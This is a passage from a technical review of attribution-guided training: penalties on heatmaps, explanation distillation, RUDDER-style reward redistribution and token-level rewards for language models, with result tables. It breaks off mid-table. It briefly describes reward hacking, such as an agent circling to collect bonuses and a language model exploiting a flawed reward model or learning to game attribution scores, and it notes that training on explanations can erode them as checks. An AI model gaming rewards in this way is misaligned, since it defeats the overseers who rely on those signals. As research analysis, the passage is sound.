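The graph prior has the best evidence. Erion and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, using data on 218 patients and 145 drugs. The prior significantly improved predictions for new patients. When they replaced the gene network with a random one, the benefit disappeared, so it came from the biological knowledge and not just from an extra penalty. Applying the same prior to plain gradients did not significantly help either.

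The sparsity prior improved predictions of ten-year survival when only 100 patients were available for training. On CIFAR-10, the smoothness prior more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point and still modestly improved accuracy on noisy ones.

### Contextual decomposition

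Rieger and colleagues avoided second derivatives by using an attribution that needs no backward pass. Contextual decomposition splits every layer's values into two parts as they move forward: β, which comes from a chosen group of inputs, and γ, which is everything else. At the output, β is the group's score. The penalty is

λ · Σ |β(group) − target|

where the sum runs over examples and groups, and the target is zero for inputs that the network should ignore. Ordinary backpropagation can train on this.

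Scoring groups also lets a penalty target single pixels while leaving combinations of pixels alone. Rieger and colleagues used this on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in the test images. Every pixel of a digit carries both colour and shape, so no mask can separate them. But a single pixel can show only colour, since shape depends on several pixels together. Penalising single pixels raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, though the network still got most digits wrong. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% with the gradient penalty and reached 10% with expected gradients, which is what a network would score by giving the same answer every time.

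A more practical test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn to classify any lesion with a patch as benign. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
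|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Input gradients | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Contextual decomposition did best, but only 0.01 better than leaving the patched images out of training. The poor result for input gradients is weak evidence against them, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings. On Decoy MNIST, where they could tune every method, input gradients scored 99.0%, expected gradients 97.8% and contextual decomposition 97.2%.

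The target importance need not be zero. On a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues pushed the network to give race more importance, so that it could learn how other features relate to race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the network wrongly marked for prison fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Removing race from the inputs had much less effect, with rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

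Rieger and colleagues wrote that expected gradients was too slow and used too much memory for the skin images. But Erion and colleagues ran the experiment on a full VGG-16 and found that expected gradients was faster than contextual decomposition and used less memory. They attributed the reported advantage of contextual decomposition to freezing the early layers and computing their outputs in advance. On Decoy MNIST, contextual decomposition took about as long as expected gradients and needed more memory, which supports Erion and colleagues. Contextual decomposition also needs a separate calculation for each group of inputs, so it suits a few groups better than thousands of single pixels.

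### Relevance in image backgrounds

ISNet applies the penalty to heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each training step computes an LRP heatmap, uses a mask to find the background, and adds the size of the relevance there to the loss. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls this background relevance minimisation. The masks are needed only in training. The trained classifier runs on whole images and has learned to ignore the background.

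Whether this works depends on the LRP rule. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, which introduced ISNet, used the ε-rule. In preliminary experiments, neither the γ-rule nor the αβ-rule produced any resistance to background bias. The paper's explanation is that the αβ-rule lacks a justification from deep Taylor decomposition, and that the attribution has to count negative evidence as well as positive. A background that lowers a rival class's score influences the decision just as much as one that raises the chosen class's score. Layer-wise feedback propagation had a similar problem with rules designed for clear heatmaps.

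The ε-rule also trained stably in very deep networks where gradient times input did not. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* credits the rule's ability to reduce noise. Since the basic rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, the improvement must come from ε. For a ReLU neuron with a positive pre-activation z, the ε-rule in effect replaces the slope of 1 with

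z / (z + ε)

This factor rises gradually from zero when the neuron switches on, so the explanation no longer jumps, and the factor's derivative shows how changing z would change the explanation. This removes part of the problem with ReLU. In the worked network, the ε-rule with ε = 0.5 gives x2 a relevance of 0.1 instead of 0, so a penalty would have a nonzero relevance to reduce. But 0.1 is still much less than 0.5, the amount the output falls without x2.

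### Relevance maps of vision transformers

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, applied a similar idea to transformers already trained on ImageNet. These models often relied on backgrounds. One classified a lemon on grass as a golf ball, and another a bus in snow as a snowplough. The models also tended to use only a few pixels of the object.

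Their relevance maps combine attention weights with gradients and range from 0 to 1. The loss has three terms:

- a background term, the mean squared relevance outside the object
- a foreground term, the mean squared gap between 1 and the relevance inside it
- a classification term, which raises the model's confidence in the class that it already predicts

The background term has a weight of 2 and the foreground term only 0.3, which leaves the model free to concentrate on the most useful parts of an object. Without the classification term, the maps resembled the masks but accuracy collapsed, so a map that matches its mask does not guarantee an accurate classifier.

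Fine-tuning needed only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. The researchers tested the models on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the base-sized ViT, one of the seven models. GradMask is another method that penalises gradients outside the object.

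| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| GradMask | 81.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 |
| Input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | 81.9 | 18.9 | 38.1 |
| Relevance maps, human masks | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 |
| Relevance maps, automatic masks | 80.4 | 23.0 | 40.8 |

Averaged over all seven models, training with relevance maps and human masks raised accuracy by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 0.8 on ImageNet. Accuracy on sketches rose by only 0.9 points, which fits the explanation that the method helps by making models ignore the background, since sketches have little of it.

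These are the strongest results for an attribution penalty on large image models, because the test images came from different sources than the training images and the shortcuts occurred naturally. The comparison with the gradient methods is less conclusive, because Chefer and colleagues had difficulty tuning those methods and their own loss has a foreground term that the others lack. The choice of attribution may therefore explain only part of the difference.

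### Learning from another model's explanations

A penalty can also pull attributions toward those of another model. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Normally the student copies only the teacher's outputs. Explanation matching adds the squared difference between their attributions to the loss:

loss = task loss + β · ‖a_student − a_teacher‖²

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes two earlier methods of this kind: e²KD, which aligns the heatmaps of image classifiers, and AD-KD, which transfers attributions to compressed language models. Its own method uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to guide RoBERTa, a much smaller model that sorts short requests by their purpose.

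Common explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP mostly highlight words that fit the right class, even when a similar class shares those words. For a request to check an alarm, they may highlight "alarm", which fits a request to set one just as well, rather than "check", which distinguishes the two requests.

The paper's solution is to show Llama the full list of possible classes along with the text. The program then hides random words, records the probability Llama assigns to the right class each time, and fits a linear formula that gives each word a score. It combines these class-aware scores with scores from LIME and integrated gradients, and trains RoBERTa to match the combined scores.

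The table shows accuracy on Banking77, a set of customer questions in 77 categories. In the adversarial test, GPT-4o rewrote the questions to include keywords from a wrong category.

| Scores to match | Ordinary test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.63 | 70.29 |
| LIME | 92.82 | 75.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.02 | 77.91 |
| Class-aware | 93.41 | 78.20 |
| All three combined | 93.51 | 84.97 |

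The gain on the adversarial test is large, but the researchers chose the misleading keywords with their own class-aware scores, which may favour their method.

The scores in the integrated gradients row came from a RoBERTa model trained in the ordinary way on the same data, so they contain no outside knowledge. Surprisingly, matching them still accounts for about half of the gain on the adversarial test. With only five training examples per category, it also gave the best accuracy of any version on Banking77, 79.09% compared with 74.04% without matching. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from simply having a target for the attributions, regardless of what information the target contains. Training a model to match random scores would help to test this, but the comparison doesn't include that control.

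### Which explanations help a student most

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) compared eight attribution methods by how much they help a student model learn to translate into English. For each sentence, they computed a map of how much each source word contributed to each word of the translation, then combined this map with the student's attention scores instead of using a penalty.

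The table shows the results of multiplying the encoder's attention scores by the map. The results are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better. The teacher is a Marian model in the first three columns and mBART, a larger multilingual model, in the last.

| Attribution method | German | French | Arabic | German (mBART) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 |
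| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 |
| Gradient size | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 |

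Value zeroing sets one word's value vector to zero in an attention layer and measures how much the other words' representations change. GradientSHAP averages gradients over random references and slightly noisy inputs. The eight methods did not include LRP.

The ranking is fairly consistent across languages and teachers, but the scores do not measure ordinary translation ability. The researchers computed each map from the correct translation and gave it to the student during both training and testing, so the map contains information about the answer. They did this deliberately to compare the methods under ideal conditions.

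It is also unclear whether the most helpful maps are the most faithful. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to reproduce the maps, the maps it reproduced best also helped students most. Attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. A method may therefore rank highly because its maps have a form that transformers handle well, even if it explains the teacher no better than the others. The benefit also depends on where the maps are added. Adding the same maps to the attention between the source and the translation rarely helped and often made the student worse.

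### When the penalty is small but the reliance remains

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that all the gradient penalties constrain the explanation only at the training examples, so a network can satisfy them while still depending on the penalised feature. In Decoy MNIST, the squares for the ten digits had ten shades of grey, 25 brightness levels apart. A network could keep its output flat around each shade and change it sharply in between. The gradient with respect to the square would then be zero on every training image, although the square alone would decide the answer.

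Ross and colleagues' network did not do this, since its accuracy recovered completely. On ColorMNIST, however, the gradient penalty left the network almost entirely dependent on colour. Erion and colleagues write more generally that gradient penalties change the local decision boundary but often fail to affect the underlying decision-making. *Right for Better Reasons* responds to the limits of input gradients by instead constraining influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if its training data changed.

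Perturbation addresses the problem more directly by replacing the marked inputs with other values during training while keeping the correct answer the same. Setting x2 to zero in the worked network lowers the output from 1.5 to 1, so the loss reflects a dependence that the gradient did not. Replacing the marked inputs with random shades of grey would likewise reveal dependence on those inputs in a network that had learned ten flat steps.

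But perturbation covers only the values the program tries, and somebody has to choose sensible replacements. A grey square is easy to recolour, but removing the background from a photograph may leave an image unlike any real one. Ross and colleagues gave the need for this choice as a reason to prefer gradients, which don't require it. Heo and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches, so that the gradient penalty limits the effect of small changes around each example and perturbation tests larger ones.

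### The cost of marking inputs

These penalties all require someone or something to identify the irrelevant inputs. Ross and colleagues estimated how many examples need marking, using small coloured images that two rules could classify equally well. The network always learned the same rule unless they penalised it for using that rule's inputs. Switching it to the other rule took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. If every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough.

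"Right for the Right Reasons" also describes a method that doesn't need people to mark the irrelevant inputs. It trains one network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains a second network with a penalty for relying on them, and repeats. This produces several networks that rely on different inputs. An expert can choose between them by looking at the explanations for a handful of networks, instead of marking thousands of images. On Decoy MNIST, the second network ignored the decoy squares well enough to match the accuracy on ordinary digits.

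Simple rules and other models can also mark which inputs a network should or shouldn't rely on. Rieger and colleagues found the patches in the skin images by dividing each image into regions and selecting those whose colour differed from typical white skin, a rule that might need changing for patients with darker skin. Chefer and colleagues used masks from a model trained without labels, and these worked about as well on average as human-made masks. In text, a language model can score every word.

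Even when inputs are easy to mark, someone has to know which ones to mark. Background is sometimes useful evidence, so removing it can lower accuracy on ordinary images, as it did slightly on ImageNet. A penalty also acts only on the shortcuts that someone has noticed. The network trained to ignore patches in the skin images, for example, had learned to use rulers. Rieger and colleagues later found that rulers appeared in roughly 13% of the malignant images but only 5% of the benign ones, because doctors often photograph a suspicious lesion next to a ruler.

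## Dividing a reward among actions and words by attribution

Attributions can also help with temporal credit assignment, the problem of finding which steps contributed to a result. In reinforcement learning, an agent often takes many actions before it receives a single score. If a second model learns to predict that score, an attribution method can divide the prediction among the actions, and the agent trains on these shares as rewards.

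### One score after many steps

At each step, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and may receive a reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many algorithms improve the policy by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the average return after taking that action and then following the current policy.

Delayed rewards make Q-values hard to estimate. Monte Carlo methods average the returns of whole episodes, so chance events long after an action add noise to that action's estimate. Temporal-difference methods update each estimate from the estimate one step later, so information about a final reward travels back slowly. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that the number of updates these methods need to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the delay.

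They illustrate their solution with a watch repairer who wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known, but delivery costs vary, partly because of the weather. A model trained on past deliveries can learn how much of the cost is linked to bad weather. The repairer can then subtract that part and judge the brand from far fewer sales.

### Explaining a predicted return

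RUDDER applies the same idea to games and other tasks:

1. The agent plays episodes and stores them, and training samples more often those whose return the predictor got badly wrong.
2. A network learns to predict the return from the whole sequence of states and actions. It is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward.
3. An attribution method divides the prediction among the steps.
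4. Each step's contribution becomes its new reward, replacing the delayed one.

Any attribution method could do the third step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, but chose the difference between consecutive predictions. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients score an action using everything that happened later in the episode, so the same action in the same state can earn very different rewards in different episodes. The difference between two predictions depends only on events up to that point, and errors that the two predictions share cancel out.

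For example, suppose an agent wins a four-step game and receives a reward of 1 at the end. The network's predictions after each step are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Each step is credited with the change in the prediction, starting from zero, so the steps receive 0.5, 0, 0.4 and −0.1. These sum to 0.8, so the algorithm adds a final correction of 0.2 to bring the total to 1.

The predictor can also learn to ignore the actions that affected the return. If the last state contains a running score, it can predict the return from that score and assign no credit to earlier actions. RUDDER discourages this by giving the network the changes between consecutive states. In video games, these are pixel differences, although the network also receives the current frame.

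In the ideal case, each step's expected reward equals the change in Q-value from the previous step. The expected sum of later rewards is then zero at every step, so the agent can judge an action by averaging its immediate reward.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing a reward in this way does not change which policies are best:

1. In every complete episode, the new rewards add up to the original return.
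2. The environment is the same, so a given policy produces each episode with the same probability as before.
3. A policy's expected return is the average of the episode returns, weighted by those probabilities, so it is also the same.
4. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change.

This proof does not depend on the quality of the attribution. Random shares would also preserve the best policy if they added up correctly. A good attribution only makes that policy easier to find.

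The result assumes that episodes end, or reach a state where nothing more happens, and that future rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 at the tenth step is worth 0.39 at the first. Moving the reward to the first step would raise its value to 1 and could change which policy is best. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee is difficult to prove.

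### Results on games

In one of the artificial tasks used to test RUDDER, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two matter. The right pair of moves loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right pair far faster than temporal-difference methods did, but the researchers designed these tasks to expose the weaknesses of the rival methods.

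RUDDER's results on 52 Atari video games were less favourable. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with and without RUDDER, running each version three times. With RUDDER, PPO learned faster in 32 games, and its final scores were higher in 29 and lower in 23. Scores improved considerably in four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards. In one of them, Bowling, the redistributed reward went to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly, because training the LSTM takes time and the redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

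### Potential-based reward shaping

An older method keeps the original reward and adds bonuses for progress, but carelessly chosen bonuses can backfire. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned bonuses for progress. It rode in circles to collect them instead of going to the goal.

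Potential-based reward shaping prevents this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and paying for changes in potential:

F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. With no discount, riding in a circle earns no net bonus, because the potential returns to its starting value. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) traces the method to a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that bonuses of this form do not change the best policies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that for episodes of finite length, the potential must also be zero in every final state. The potential may change during training.

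The four-step game shows how close shaping is to RUDDER. If the network's predictions serve as potentials, with the last one set to zero, the bonuses are 0.5, 0, 0.4 and −0.9. The last step also receives the original reward of 1, so its total is 0.1, the same as in RUDDER if we count the correction as part of that step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues criticise shaping for keeping the delayed reward, but with a good potential the last bonus cancels most of it.

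*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this kind of shaping to train a language model on conversations. The reward for the last turn is the final result minus the credit already given, and the reward for each earlier turn is the rise in potential that it causes.

### Scoring a written answer

A language model chooses one token at a time, so each token can count as an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, answers have an end, and training often uses no discount. These conditions make it easier to redistribute reward, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy in this setting.

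The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to score whole answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. It therefore reinforces a false sentence in an otherwise excellent answer as much as the rest.

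An alternative to attribution is to measure how promising each partial answer is. VinePPO, described in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), does this by having the model finish the answer several times from an intermediate point and averaging the rewards. This requires the model to generate a lot of extra text, whereas gradient-based attribution scores every token with only one backward pass through the reward model.

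### From attribution scores to shares

Attribution scores rarely add up to the reward, so a program has to convert them into shares. Suppose a four-token answer has a reward of 1 and attribution scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. There are several ways to divide the reward:

| Token | Score | Softmax | Divided by the sum | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
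| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | −1 | 0.03 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Each column of shares adds up to 1. The fourth token lowered the score, but the softmax gives it a small reward and absolute values give it a substantial one, while plain division gives it a penalty. Only plain division keeps the signs, but it gives very large shares when the scores nearly cancel, as relevance propagation's basic rule does.

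The softmax avoids this, but it can reverse the credit when the reward is negative. Suppose a bad answer has a reward of −1 and its four tokens have scores of −2, −1, 0 and 1. The softmax gives the largest share to the last token, the only one that helped, so that token receives a penalty of 0.64, while the first token, which did the most harm, receives a penalty of only 0.03. Plain division would give the first token a penalty of 1 and the last a reward of 0.5.

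### Additive explanations as token rewards

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP and LIME to divide the reward among tokens. Both methods fit a simple formula in which each token adds a fixed amount to the score. SHAP's amounts are Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a token over the possible combinations of the other tokens.

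In their example, a reward model gives "I like apples" a score of 2.1. The word "apples" adds 1.2 when every other word is hidden, 1.0 when only "I" is visible, 1.2 when only "like" is visible and 1.2 when both are. The Shapley weights for these cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value of "apples" is 1.17. The values for "I" and "like" are 0.32 and 0.62, and the three add up to 2.1, apart from rounding.

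The method then works as follows:

1. The reward model scores the finished answer.
2. SHAP or LIME gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares.
3. The program pays part of the reward according to these shares and keeps the rest in its original form.
4. PPO trains the language model on the result.

The balance between the parts can be fixed, or an automatic search can tune it. Koo and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which models the results of earlier trials to choose the next setting. They ran 25 short trials and kept the setting with the best reward on held-out prompts.

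The models were trained on two collections of prompts, one about helpfulness. The table shows their average reward-model scores and how often an outside judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred their answers to those the model gave before reinforcement learning. The preference rates are corrected for answer length.

| Division of the reward | Helpfulness: score | Helpfulness: preferred (%) | UltraFeedback: score | UltraFeedback: preferred (%) |
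|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 |
| Attention weights | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 |

The tuned combination did best in this comparison, but the evidence for attribution itself is weaker. On UltraFeedback, SHAP alone did worse with the outside judge than leaving the reward undivided, and the reward model's attention weights, which need no explanation method, beat both SHAP and LIME. Shapley values also require a lot of computation. Even with a shortcut, the number of reward-model evaluations can grow with the square of the answer's length, reaching 40,000 for an answer of 200 tokens.

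### Grad2Reward

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, used a language model as the judge. They worked on open-ended questions, mostly in medicine and science, where each question has a list of criteria and each criterion is worth a number of points. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each criterion, the method has five steps:

1. The judge reads the answer and outputs "True" or "False".
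2. If the verdict is "True", a backward pass computes the gradient of its log probability with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the judge.
3. Gradient times input, summed over the embedding's entries, gives the token's attribution score.
4. A softmax turns the scores into shares, and each token receives its share of the criterion's points.
5. Each token's credit is its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens, and GRPO compares these credits across the group.

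Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. The scores measure how much each token contributed to the verdict, not to the reward, so the softmax still assigns the largest penalties to the tokens that did most to produce a "True" for a fault.

With the softmax shares from the earlier example, the credits are 1, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.03. The first token always gets the whole reward, whatever its attribution score, because its credit includes its own share and the shares of all later tokens.

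The table shows the scores that a much larger model gave the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on four sets of questions. RuscaRL is a rival method that uses the criteria to guide exploration. The gradient-size rows are for versions that use the length of the gradient, measured in two ways, in place of step 3.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
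| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| Gradient size (L1) | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Gradient size (L2) | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

Grad2Reward beat GRPO on all four sets, and on the two medical sets it reached GRPO's performance in roughly half as many training steps. Both versions of gradient size did worse than GRPO on HealthBench and RaR-Science, so splitting the reward into smaller pieces is not enough, and the choice of attribution matters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even gradient size clearly improves on GRPO, but their comparison lists the untrained model's scores in the GRPO row instead of GRPO's own.

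Replacing the frozen copy with a stronger judge, a model of 30 billion parameters, raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9 and left the RaR-Science score at 43.5.

### Process-to-token attribution

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, started from a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution. A step can still contain hundreds of tokens, so they divided its score further:

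1. A token's influence I_i is how much the step's score would fall if a null token, which carries little meaning, replaced it.
2. Measuring this directly would take one run of the reward model per token. Multiplying the gradient at the token's embedding by the difference between that embedding and the null token's gives an estimate for every token in one backward pass.
3. Each token's weight w_i is the size of its influence divided by the total size of all influences in the step.
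4. Each token's reward is the step's score R plus a bonus.

I_i ≈ (gradient at e_i) · (e_i − e_null)

reward_i = R + η · w_i · R

Here e_i is the token's embedding, and η, which is not a learning rate here, is set to 0.5. The program adds these rewards to the GRPO advantage, which still depends on whether the final answer is correct.

If the four-token example were one step with a score of 1, the rewards would be 1.25, 1.125, 1 and 1.125. The harmful fourth token gets the same reward as the helpful second one because the weights ignore signs. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the signs, but it performed worse. They suggest the reason is that positive and negative bonuses within a step are usually unbalanced.

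The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests after training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Final answer and undivided step scores | 50.6 |
| Divided, with signs | 52.6 |
| Divided, without signs | 53.8 |
| Divided, without signs, different null token | 50.3 |

Dividing the scores within steps added 3.2 points, more than the step scores did. But the gain depended on the choice of null token. The reward model's padding token, which almost never appears inside a solution, worked best. Using the token that marks the end of a reply removed the entire gain, probably because the reward model associates that token with finished answers. Attribution methods that compare an input with a reference are also sensitive to the choice of reference.

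### When the division changes the best answer

Process-to-token attribution doesn't preserve the total reward, so RUDDER's proof doesn't apply to it. A 10-token step with a score of 0.8 receives a total reward of 8.4, while a 20-token step with the same score receives 16.4. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer sequences. GRPO's usual averaging over an answer's tokens would offset some of this advantage.

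Grad2Reward's shares add up to the judge's points, so the answer with the highest total is still the best one. But the method's update doesn't use the total. A token's credit leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens, which is harmless only if later tokens can't change those rewards. Here they can, because the judge scores the finished answer before the softmax divides the points. Suppose two answers differ only in their last token and the judge gives both 1 point. If the last token's share is 0.03 in one answer and 0.5 in the other, training favours the ending with the larger share.

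Koo and colleagues offer a proof that their rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and so preserve the best policy. Their potential after each token is the sum of the attribution scores so far. But those scores come from the finished answer, so the same opening words can have different potentials depending on how the answer ends. The proof also uses the raw scores, while the experiments use a softmax.

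### What wrong credit costs

A model can train badly even when the divided rewards add up to the right total. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using a reward model that scores only whole answers. The table shows how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on two public tests.

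| Method | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| Process-to-token attribution | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Differences between prefix scores (RED) | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| Direction-aware credit | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| Direction-aware credit, shuffled | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| Direction-aware credit, size only | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Process-to-token attribution performed about as well as GRPO. Wu and colleagues designed it for step scores, so this test was outside its intended use, but its gains may not carry over to ordinary reward models.

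RED scores the answer so far after each token and rewards that token with the change in score, which is RUDDER's preferred method applied to text. The potential at each point depends only on the words so far, so RED avoids the problem with Koo and colleagues' proof. RED still did far worse than GRPO. A likely reason is that its reward model learned to score finished answers, whereas RUDDER trains its network to predict the return at every step.

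Hu and colleagues' own method asks a different question. Attribution estimates how much a token contributed to the score, while their method estimates whether making that token more likely would raise it. The answer also depends on which other tokens the model might have chosen. If d_t is this estimated effect for token t, A is the answer's advantage and T is the number of tokens, the token's weight is

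w_t = T · softmax(A · d_t / τ)

where τ controls how uneven the weights are. The weights average 1, and multiplying A by them strengthens some updates and weakens others. This is closer to sensitivity than to contribution, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues rejected sensitivity for RUDDER because it can miss actions that mattered. For choosing the size of a small update, however, sensitivity is arguably the relevant quantity.

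The last two rows of the table are controls. Shuffling the weights among an answer's tokens brought the results below GRPO, so the benefit came from putting the weights on the right tokens. Keeping only the size of the effect, without its direction, ruined the model. None of the three attribution methods above was tested with shuffled shares by its developers, so we don't know how much of their gains depends on correct attributions.

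### Exploiting the reward model

Redistributing the reward can't fix a flawed reward model. If the highest-scoring answer exploits an error in the reward model, a division that preserves the best policy still trains the network toward that answer, and the network may reach it sooner because it learns faster.

Koo and colleagues argue that explanation-based rewards reduce this kind of overfitting. On the helpfulness prompts, SHAP and the undivided reward led to almost the same reward-model score, but the outside judge preferred SHAP's answers. On UltraFeedback, however, SHAP raised the reward-model score from 4.35 to 4.46, while the judge's preference fell from 57.6% to 53.8%.

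Two larger models from different developers also gave Grad2Reward's answers higher marks, so its gains are less likely to come from exploiting the training judge. But those models used the same kind of criteria, and an answer can meet many criteria and still contain errors. Zhang and colleagues present an answer about malaria drugs as an example of improved accuracy, but it describes chloroquine as ineffective against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the main malaria parasites, and later as effective against most strains of malaria.

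## What training does to the explanations it uses

People use explanations to check networks as well as to train them. A heatmap can show that a classifier relies on the background, and a language model's written reasoning can show that it cheated on a task. An explanation may stop working as a check once training has used it. The risk depends mostly on whether training rewards a network for having a particular explanation or only uses the explanation to decide which parts of the network to update.

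### Where each method falls

Layer-wise feedback propagation (LFP) uses attribution only to assign credit within the network. Weber and colleagues describe it as explaining where a reward came from rather than explaining a decision. The reward depends only on the network's outputs, regardless of how relevance is distributed, so a network gets no extra reward for a tidy heatmap or one that avoids certain inputs.

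In a ReLU network, weight-scaled gradient descent makes the same updates as LFP without computing any relevance, so any damage LFP does to the explanations of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) would also occur with weight-scaled gradient descent. With other activation functions, LRP's approximations do affect the weights. For example, both LFP and LRP treat SiLU as a straight line through zero. An LRP heatmap would repeat the approximation that may have misdirected training, so a different explanation method would be a better check.

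Masks and scales also route credit, as long as the program treats the attributions as constants when it computes gradients. If it differentiates through them, training can lower the loss by changing the attributions themselves. Even when the attributions are constants, masks can change explanations indirectly. Networks trained with excitation dropout used about twice as many neurons as those trained with standard dropout, which probably spreads out their relevance too. This reflects a real change in how the network works, because it has to learn to do without the neurons that the method removes.

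Token rewards usually come from explaining a frozen reward model while a separate language model learns. Training doesn't change the reward model, but it does change the text the reward model scores. The language model may learn to produce tokens that get high attribution scores, whether or not they improve the answer. Dividing the reward among tokens in a way that preserves the best policy removes the long-run benefit of doing this, but several of the methods for language models don't have that property.

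With attribution penalties and explanation matching, the explanation is itself the target.

| Use of attribution | Network explained | Does training reward a particular explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| LFP | The one in training | No |
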